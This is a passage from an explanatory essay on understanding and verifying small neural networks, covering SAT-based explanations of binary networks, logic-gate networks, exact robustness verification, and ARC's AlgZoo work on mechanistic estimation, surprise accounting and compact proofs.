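Here zᵢ is the rating on criterion i, and μ(A) is the importance of the set A. For a binary neuron, zᵢ is 1 if input i matches its weight and 0 if it doesn't, while μ(A) is 1 if A has at least τ members and 0 otherwise. So S is 1 exactly when at least τ inputs match.

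This is a theorem, and Baaj and Prade report no experiments. They argue that the rules make good explanations because each one shows which inputs are enough to activate the neuron. That works well for four inputs, but a neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 has 184,756 rules, and one with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 has more than 10²³⁴. All the rules for the larger neuron can be replaced by one condition, "at least 392 inputs match their weights". A single rule can explain one output, but this condition describes the neuron much better.

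### How a solver proves something about every input

A majority vote is a simple example of a neuron that counts. It has three inputs, each true or false, and its output y is true when at least two of them are true. Most SAT solvers need this in the form of clauses, each of which lists several statements and requires at least one to be true. Six clauses are enough for the majority vote:

- For each pair of inputs, at least one of the pair is false or y is true.
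- For each pair of inputs, at least one of the pair is true or y is false.

A network's clauses are the clauses for all its neurons, with each layer's outputs used as the next layer's inputs. To prove that the network has some property, we add clauses that encode the property's negation and use the solver to check whether all the clauses can be true together. The solver sets one variable to a trial value and derives the other values this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the trial values that caused it and tries again.

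For example, we can ask whether the majority vote's output can be false when x₁ and x₂ are true. It can't, because that combination would violate the first kind of clause for x₁ and x₂. The solver proves this for both values of x₃ without trying either.

Neurons with more inputs are harder to translate into clauses, because clauses cannot directly express a count. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a network with only a few hundred neurons can need millions of variables and clauses. Some solvers avoid this by handling counts directly. For example, a neuron might output true when at least two of its three inputs are true. If its output is true and one input is false, such a solver immediately infers that the other two inputs are true.

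### Inputs that guarantee an output

Solvers can also find inputs that are enough to produce an output. A set of inputs is an abductive explanation if their values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and removing any one of them would lose that guarantee. If the inputs to the majority vote are true, true and false, the only abductive explanation of its output is the pair x₁ and x₂. If all three inputs are true, each of the three pairs is an abductive explanation.

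An abductive explanation has no unnecessary members, but a smaller explanation may exist. Suppose y is true when x₁ is true or when x₂ and x₃ are both true. If all three are true, x₁ is an abductive explanation by itself, and so is the pair x₂ and x₃.

To find such an explanation, a program starts with all the inputs and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if the solver shows that the rest still guarantee the output. With three true inputs to the majority vote, it can remove x₁, but must then keep x₂ and x₃. If it had started with x₃, it would have kept x₁ and x₂, so the explanation depends on the order in which it tries the inputs.

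Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, applied this method to networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets the total to zero. Kar and colleagues represented each neuron at each time step by a true-or-false variable, with a logical equation for whether it fires, and proved that these equations describe the network's behaviour exactly. One group of networks had weights of 0 or 1 and distinguished only the digits 1, 5 and 9. Another had weights of −1, 0 or 1 and distinguished all ten digits.

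| Digits | Hidden neurons | Average search time | Average pixels in an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 9 | 8 | 3 minutes | 98 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 16 | 8 minutes | 214 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 32 | 8 minutes | 164 |
| All ten | 32 | 60 minutes | 280 |
| All ten | 64 | 47 minutes | 432 |
| All ten | 128 | 16 minutes | 437 |

These times are for a solver that can do whole-number arithmetic. With a purely logical translation, the searches for the three-digit networks took 6 to 11 hours on average.

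The explanations are precise but not very informative. If 214 pixels guarantee the output, we know that the other 570 could change without affecting it, but we don't know what about those 214 pixels makes the network classify the image as a 5.

Kar and colleagues compare their method with SHAP, a popular technique that estimates each input's relevance from samples of the network's behaviour. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. The figure fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million, and it also depends on where Kar and colleagues set the cutoff for relevance. An abductive explanation never includes an unconnected pixel. This advantage comes from looking inside the network and doesn't require binary values. Anyone with the weights of an ordinary network can see which inputs are unconnected, and Kar and colleagues cite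 earlier work that found abductive explanations for networks with real-valued weights.

### Networks trained as logic gates

Some researchers train networks of logic gates instead of weighted sums. A gate with two binary inputs can compute any of 16 functions, including AND, OR and exclusive-or. Training can't gradually turn an AND gate into an OR gate, so the researchers treat the inputs A and B as numbers between 0 and 1 and replace the gates with formulas, such as AB for AND and A + B − AB for OR. Each gate starts as a mixture of all 16 formulas, and training adjusts the proportions. When training ends, each gate keeps only the function with the largest share.

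Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, also train the connections between gates, which earlier networks of this kind had usually fixed at random. They compare their LILogicNet with two earlier designs, DiffLogicNet and LogicTreeNet, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Network | Images | Gates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILogicNet | Digits | 8,000 | 98.45% |
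| LILogicNet | Digits | 32,000 | 98.95% |
| DiffLogicNet | Digits | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| LogicTreeNet | Digits | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| LILogicNet | Photographs | 256,000 | 60.98% |
| LogicTreeNet | Photographs | 61 million | 86.21% |

The 8,000-gate network has a single layer, with 800 gates for each digit. Each gate takes two pixels as input, and the network predicts the digit with the most true gates. The gate count excludes the circuitry that counts the true gates, which takes up about three quarters of the network's logic blocks on a reconfigurable chip.

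Each gate is very simple. A typical one might be true when one pixel is bright and another is dark. But a reader can't tell from a list of 8,000 such gates, though it is exact, how the network distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Algebra helps a little, because the formula for a gate with inputs A and B is the sum of a constant, a multiple of A, a multiple of B and a multiple of AB. Adding up the 800 formulas for a digit gives a score with at most 784 terms for single pixels and 800 for pairs. We could display the single-pixel terms as a picture, which might show that bright pixels on the left count against a 3. This would be a higher-level description that isn't contained in any individual gate.

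### Looking for gates in ordinary networks

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) ask whether ordinary networks also learn logic gates. They trained gate networks and ReLU networks on the truth tables of logical formulas, and counted a table as correct only if every row was right. The gate networks got 97.1% of the tables right, and the ReLU networks got between 98.7% and 99.9%, depending on their size. The trained gate networks' circuits were short enough to read, averaging about ten variables and operators when written as formulas.

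They then counted the units that take at most two values across all possible inputs, as a logic gate's output must. Every unit in a gate network meets this condition by design. In the ReLU networks, about 11% of units in the first hidden layer met it, and about 20% on average across all hidden layers. Li and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether ordinary networks reason logically.

The staircase network is a good reason to doubt this conclusion. Its first hidden neuron counts the switches that are up, so it takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and fails the test. The second takes only 0 and 1 and passes. Yet the first neuron is at least as easy to understand as the second, and the network computes exclusive-or perfectly, so a neuron can take more than two values without being illogical or obscure.

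Li and colleagues also tried turning each ReLU unit into a true-or-false one, counting it as true whenever its activation was at least as high as when all the network's inputs were 0. After this change, between 55% and 57% of units exactly matched some gate applied to two units in the previous layer, but most of the matches were with the "gate" that is always true.

This result may reflect the test more than the networks. A ReLU activation is never negative, so if a unit's activation is 0 when all the inputs are 0, no other input can lower it, and the test labels the unit true for every input, whatever it computes. Both hidden neurons of the staircase network would count as "always true", although the second is an AND gate. A different way of dividing activations into true and false might recover many more useful gates.

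### The costs of having only two values

Kar and colleagues say that a binary network needs considerably more neurons than an ordinary one to reach an acceptable accuracy. If so, each neuron may be simpler while the network as a whole is harder to understand. The evidence is mixed. Courbariaux and colleagues' binary network made almost as few errors reading handwritten digits as an ordinary one, but the task is easy and the network's large hidden layers gave it ample capacity. LogicTreeNet needed 61 million gates to reach 86% accuracy on photographs.

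A binary neuron also responds to its inputs in an all-or-nothing way. Changing x₂ from −1 to +1 flips the output of Baaj and Prade's neuron if exactly one other input matches its weight, and otherwise does nothing, so we can't say how much x₂ contributes without knowing the other inputs. In an active ReLU neuron, a small change to an input changes the activation in proportion to the weight, as long as the neuron stays active. We can therefore often describe a ReLU network near a given input by a simple weighted sum. In a binary network, a single flipped neuron can flip others in the next layer, but many other changes have no effect on the next layer.

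### What exact checking has achieved

Researchers have mostly used logical translations to verify networks, which means proving that they have some desired property, usually robustness. For a binary input, a network is robust if changing up to a certain number of bits never changes its output. For an image, the limit may instead be on how much each pixel can change. An exact verifier either proves that the network is robust for a given input or finds a change that alters the output.

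*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave an early method for translating binary networks into logical clauses, but this did not make them easier to verify than ordinary networks. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that earlier verifiers for binary networks scaled even worse than those for real-valued networks. Jia and Rinard built a solver that handles counts directly, which made verification over 100 times faster. They also trained the networks to have low neuron thresholds and many zero weights, spread evenly across the layers. Their system then verified binary image classifiers 338 to 2,441 times faster than a leading exact verifier took to verify real-valued networks with the same architecture. In most cases, the two kinds of network were correct and provably robust on a similar proportion of images.

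Binary values were only part of the reason for this large improvement. Jia and Rinard also had to design the networks and the solver to suit each other. Someone given a binary network trained without verification in mind could not expect the same speed.

By 2025, researchers were also checking the solvers. Yang and colleagues had their solver write out a proof of each negative answer, and a separate, formally verified program then checked the proof. On a set of robustness problems, they obtained machine-checked answers for 99% of the cases where no harmful change exists, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. The checking also exposed a bug in their solver during development.

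Yang and colleagues also estimated how many changes within the limit would alter the output. Such an estimate is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because almost any trained network has some changes that fool it. They obtained checked estimates for 86% of these questions, compared with 4% for the earlier method. However, methods that translate networks into logic can still handle only much smaller networks than other approaches can. Those approaches use approximate bounds on each neuron's activation, and Yang and colleagues note that such tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions.

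A network that uses only finitely many values can still be hard to verify. Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they use small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, instead of floating-point numbers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying them is PSPACE-hard if the required property is a formula about the individual bits of the output. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Verifying ReLU networks in exact real arithmetic is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, is easier. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical 8-bit networks are harder to verify in practice.

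### When a proof is about a slightly different network

Most verifiers for ordinary networks model them with real numbers, but the networks run on floating-point numbers. Rounding can change a sum, so a property proved for the equations may not hold for the program.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such failures are a practical problem. They efficiently found inputs to a trained network that disproved an exact verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks for which another verifier, based on approximate bounds, gave wrong results.

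Verifiers can allow for rounding by using intervals instead of single numbers in the proof. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) uses intervals wide enough to cover every method of rounding and every order of addition. This doubles the memory required and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the guarantees of supposedly sound verifiers apply to an ideal, full-precision network and not to the one people use. Some tools analyse the program itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests such tools on 912 pieces of code, from single activation functions to whole networks, and notes that they do not scale well to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses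 guarantees for floating-point programs. Quantising a network can also invalidate a proof. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) cites a study by Giacobbe and colleagues in which verification gave very different results for quantised networks and their real-valued or floating-point counterparts.

A binary network has a clear advantage here because counting matches involves no rounding. This holds only if the program compares whole-number counts with whole-number thresholds, as Jia and Rinard's translation does. If it does batch normalisation in floating point, rounding could still flip the output of a neuron whose sum is almost exactly at the threshold.

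### Checking an explanation and grasping it

A solver can prove that no change to three pixels will make a network classify a particular 7 as a 1, but the proof may not show how the network recognises a 7. The proof may have millions of steps, and it establishes only that the clauses encoding the network and such a change can't all be true together. A machine can check every step, which is an excellent reason to believe the result. But a person who read the whole proof would learn that a huge number of combinations of neuron values can't occur, and might see no pattern in them.

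Exact checking is more helpful when a person already has an explanation. Suppose someone thinks that a binary network outputs +1 exactly when its two inputs differ. She can write this as a formula and have the solver search for an input on which the formula and the network disagree. If there isn't one, her explanation gives the right output for every input. She can test claims about hidden neurons in the same way, such as the claim that one changes its output only for a particular mismatch. With two inputs, she could try all four cases herself, but a solver may be able to check a network with more input combinations than anyone could try.

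A binary network can make it much easier to check whether an explanation is right, but someone still has to think of the explanation and express it in logic. A solver can compare a network with exclusive-or because exclusive-or has an exact definition. "It looks for a horizontal stroke above a slanting one" might be a good explanation of how a network recognises a 7, but nobody can check it exactly until they have specified which of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images contain those strokes.

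## What full understanding of a small network requires

An explanation can pass a solver's check on every input and still leave out how the network works. We need a standard for when an explanation is complete before we can say that anyone fully understands a network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed one in January 2026, during a debate over whether interpretability should aim for complete or merely useful explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks with an accompanying essay. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers set during training, and do simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not reached that level of understanding for a network with 432 parameters,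 despite a lot of work.

### An explanation as an estimate of performance

ARC proposes that explaining a trained network amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, nearly equivalently, its accuracy. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, without sampling its behaviour.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and no bias, and its two inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We could estimate its average activation by running it on thousands of random input pairs and averaging the results. We could also calculate the average from the weights, without running the neuron. The weighted sum of the inputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

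ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a stranger example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, and we then run it on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should keep the estimate of 0 for the unchecked inputs and answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to show that those inputs behave like the ones it checked. This is a poor guess at the average, since 100 results out of 100 are excellent evidence. But ARC wants the estimator to find the reason for the average, and sampling can only indicate that there is one. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. The estimator may answer 1 only when it has found that explanation. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

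Full understanding of a network matters in practice because it could help estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

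A mechanistic estimate can also be very bad. If a network chooses between ten answers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

### Error for a given amount of computing

One way is to compare the estimate with sampling. If a network is right with probability p and we run it on N random inputs, the proportion of right answers differs from p by a mean squared error of

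p(1 − p)/N

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs gives a mean squared error of about 0.0000045, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so all 10,000 take about 29 million. To match sampling, a mechanistic method would have to come equally close with the same number of multiplications.

A method's estimate might be accurate for one network by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks. These can be trained from different random starting weights or, to save compute, made by copying one network and adding noise to its weights.

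ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, for any network and any budget, if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The advice can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, so it could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts and requires the method to estimate the average output over the second part for a randomly chosen value of the first. The first part generally has far too many possible values for the advice to list all the answers.

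### Surprise accounting

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the network's performance remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation. Without it, people could make any result look inevitable by adding enough convenient facts.

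ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise. Better explanations reduce the total:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
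|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the OR gate helps because it outputs true for three quarters of random inputs. The pattern of NOT gates saves almost nothing by itself, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

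ARC defines full understanding as having an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. We know that number for this circuit because ARC chose one half at random, built the other as its negation, and joined them with an OR gate. The 23 coincidences in the explanation are the ones ARC built into the circuit, so we should not expect a better explanation except by chance. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

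The standard is harder to apply to trained networks, because nobody knows how many bits of optimisation training supplied. The weights give an upper limit. For example, ten weights stored as 32-bit numbers contain 320 bits, so training can't have supplied more than that. Below the limit, ARC has to judge whether the two numbers plausibly match.

### The network with ten parameters

The simplest network that ARC analyses finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It is recurrent, meaning it reads its inputs one at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Its two hidden neurons, p and q, start at 0.

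ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version in which all ten weights are +1 or −1. For each input x, the neurons' new values are

p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x)
q′ = ReLU(p − q − x)

After the second input, the score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p. The network outputs the position with the higher score.

For the input (2, 1), the first number sets the hidden neurons to (2, 0). At the next step, the sum for p is −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, which becomes 0, and the sum for q is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. The hidden neurons are now (0, 1). The scores are −1 and 1, so the network outputs the second position, which is correct because 1 is smaller than 2.

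The network gives the right answer for every pair of unequal numbers. After it reads x₁, one neuron holds the positive part of x₁, p, and the other holds its negative part, q, so p − q = x₁. At the second step, the two neurons' sums are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The positive sum stays the same and the negative one becomes zero. The final scores are then x₂ − x₁ for the first position and x₁ − x₂ for the second, so the smaller number always has the higher score.

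The trained version has less tidy weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC first rescales its neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which doesn't change the output. The updates then have the form

p′ = ReLU(−αp + βq + x)
q′ = ReLU(γp − δq − x)

where α and δ are between 0 and 1, and β and γ are at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is Bq − Ap, where A and B are positive. This difference, D, should be positive exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂.

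The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the same neurons stay active, so D is a fixed weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, and D always has the right sign. For example, when x₁ is positive and x₂ is less than αx₁, only q is active, so D is positive. That is the right sign, because α is at most 1 and so x₂ is less than x₁.

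The other two wedges contain the diagonal line where x₁ = x₂. Both neurons are active there, and

D = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂

The network would be perfect if a₁ and a₂ were equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is still wrong in a thin region along each half of the diagonal. For instance, if a₁ were 1.0005 and a₂ were 1, the inputs 1 and 1.0002 would give D = 0.0003, and the network would wrongly choose the second number as the smaller.

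The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle that the two slivers cover. Changing the slope of a 45-degree line by one part in 2,048 turns it by 1/4,096 of a radian, so the slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC got this estimate with a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

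The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of α, β, γ and δ is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for which of the two coefficients of D is larger in each of the four wedges away from the diagonal.
- 22 bits for the near equality of a₁ and a₂ in the two wedges on the diagonal, at 11 bits each.

The calculation is almost exact, so hardly any surprise remains, and the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used to select the network, since the coefficients probably wouldn't have become so nearly equal without it.

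The total could be slightly lower. In each of the four wedges away from the diagonal, the ratio of the coefficients is α, β, γ or δ, and the first 14 bits already include whether each of these is above 1. Leaving out the repeated checks saves four bits, giving 36. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that the total depends on how concisely somebody writes the argument as well as on the network.

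### Why checking every region fails for deeper networks

ARC calls this analysis "brute force" because it goes through the linear regions one by one. That works for six regions, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth, and in a recurrent network every extra number in the list is like an extra layer.

Two neurons over two steps can be on or off in 16 combinations, but only six occur. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁴⁸. Most of them presumably never occur, but even a tiny fraction would be too many. If checking each region adds just one bit of surprise, an explanation that covers 14,000 regions contains more bits of surprise than there are bits in the network's weights, assuming 32 bits per weight. Such an explanation can't count as full understanding, however accurate it is, and it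 would also take far more computing than sampling.

The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input, and identifies the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC delayed the problem here by finding approximate symmetries among the weights, which let one calculation replace several similar ones. Using more or fewer of these symmetries gave two estimates of the network's accuracy that required different amounts of computation, and ARC says it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it achieved full understanding. Here too, the analysis led to a better network, built by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

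### The 432-parameter network

For the network that reads ten numbers, ARC changed its approach and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. It found five, and most of the weights that matter to them are close to +1, −1 or 0. If we round the weights to those values and write n₂ for neuron 2, and so on, the updates are

n₂′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
n₆′ = ReLU(n₂ − x)
n₇′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
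n₁′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The table follows them as the network reads 3, 5, 4 and 1:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or 0 if none of them was positive. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. When 5 arrives after 3, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number.

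Neurons 6 and 1 hold almost the same gap, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. In the last row, neuron 6 leaves out the 4, which makes no difference because 5 is still the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so the maximum falls to 4 and the gap to 3. When a neuron leaves out the largest number, its maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

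But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't just be a noisy copy. ARC has not matched most of its neurons to anything in the hand-built version. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, which makes their jobs harder to isolate. The errors from rounding the weights also grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons, and ARC has not accounted for them. Above all, the explanation does not yield the 95.3% accuracy figure or show why the network is wrong on the remaining 4.7% of lists.

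ARC therefore set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. ARC says this would be a major breakthrough, even though the network's weights would fit on a page.

### Attempts to meet the challenge

A forum commenter on *AlgZoo* modelled four of the neurons as combinations of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variance in their activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The commenter said this was far from complete by ARC's standards, because it covered only some of the neurons and only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern.

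Martin Keane set every input to zero except the two largest and found that the network was then right every time. With these simpler inputs, he could see the hidden activations move along a spiral as the network read the list, and the position on the spiral indicated which place in the list to choose. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, indicated whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

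Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied that once we know which neurons are active at each step, we can combine the steps into a single linear calculation. There is a separate calculation for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. He found that each calculation depends mainly on two or three combinations of activations. He wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and he gave no estimate of the accuracy.

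His first finding also suggests why one was hard to get. If the network never fails when the other eight numbers are zero, its mistakes must come from those eight numbers. An account of how it handles the top two could be entirely correct and still give no information about how often the network fails.

ARC's later paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a different kind of network, an ordinary layered one whose weights are still random. Its method extends the calculation for the neuron with weights 3 and 4. It first treats the activations in each layer as if they followed bell curves, then tracks the most important departures from this, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions beat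 sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, and sometimes matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried to make the code fast.

This doesn't meet the challenge, because training can make other departures from the bell curve important, and the method provides no way to determine which to track. It also breaks down as networks get deeper. ARC has since started a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to improve the method. The contest begins with random networks, and its description calls the problem for trained ones "remarkably hard". The 432-parameter challenge therefore still appears to be open.

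### The algorithm for modular addition

Many researchers would say they can already fully explain some small networks, and their usual example is a network that does modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out how it solved the rest.

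The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock is easier to follow. To add 7 and 8, we turn them into angles of 210 and 240 degrees. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. A network can't add angles directly if it stores them as sines and cosines, but it can use the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

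and a similar one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others.

With one circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as it does. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 score 0.87, and with 113 numbers the neighbours score 0.998. Multiplying all the angles by a whole number gives another circle, with the numbers in a different order. Multiplying by 5 lowers the scores of 2 and 4 to −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied mainly on five such circles, each corresponding to a frequency in Fourier analysis. Removing those frequencies from the scores damaged its performance, but removing the others did not.

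Later research revised this account. The physics and AI institute IAIFI describes how small changes to a network's architecture switched it abruptly to another algorithm, called Pizza. In Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 8 o'clock lies in the direction of 7:30, or 225 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 450 degrees again. When the two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other circles. Both algorithms use Fourier frequencies, so someone who looked only for those frequencies could easily mistake one for the other.

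The original account also did little to explain how ReLU neurons do the necessary multiplication. In 2024, Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross proposed an explanation for networks that use the Pizza algorithm, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates an integral that gives the required result.

The Fourier algorithm is a far better explanation for a person than anything we have for the 432-parameter network. From it, a person can learn what the network represents, why the method works, and what would happen if a frequency were missing. ARC mentions modular addition as earlier work aimed at full understanding, but thinks the field is still far from fully understanding the AlgZoo networks in ARC's sense of the term. Identifying an algorithm doesn't by itself show how accurately the network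 carries it out. For modular addition, researchers could measure the accuracy without deducing it, because they could try all 12,769 input pairs, but nobody can try every list of ten real numbers.

### Compact proofs

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to see how much it shortens a proof about the network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few whole numbers. They devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and judged each proof by its length and by how close the bound came to the true accuracy.

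Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers between 1 and 64 this means checking 16,777,216 cases. A very short proof can show that the accuracy is at least 0%, but this is true of any network. A proof that improves on these has to use knowledge of how the network works. For example, if we know that a network finds the largest number by giving it the most weight and then copying it, we can check the copying separately for each possible number, then work out how much the smaller numbers could interfere. This takes far fewer steps than trying every list. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds on its accuracy.

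The hand-built network with ten weights is an ideal case by this standard, since a few lines of algebra prove that it is right for infinitely many inputs. ARC supported the research on compact proofs but doesn't expect the approach to work for large networks, because a proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including ways unrelated to how the network succeeds. Suppose 100 stray effects each shift a score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total shift will typically be about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out all of them going the same way has to allow for a shift of 1. In the experiments, the proven bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter.

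A mechanistic estimate may assume that the stray effects are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC compares this to estimating that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros in the long run, which is sensible although nobody has proved it. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a transformer from the study of compact proofs. He estimated the average probability the network gives the correct answer on lists without repeated numbers. His reasoning roughly follows one of the proofs but approximates the stray effects instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, the results came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

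However, an estimate like this can be badly wrong if there is structure nobody has noticed, while a validly proven bound holds regardless. An engineer who has to guarantee a minimum accuracy would reasonably prefer a loose proven bound to a close estimate.

### Estimates that nobody understands

An accurate estimate of a network's performance need not help anyone understand the network, even though ARC calls its goal "full understanding". A program could take in the weights and a very long file of advice, and output an estimated accuracy of 95.3%. If its calculation were mechanistic and efficient enough, the program would meet ARC's challenge, but we might know no more than before about how the network finds the second-largest number.

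ARC accepts this, and expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm will read the explanation. ARC contrasts this with almost all other interpretability research, which aims for a partial understanding that people can have, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its own approach. However, FAR.AI's summary of an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

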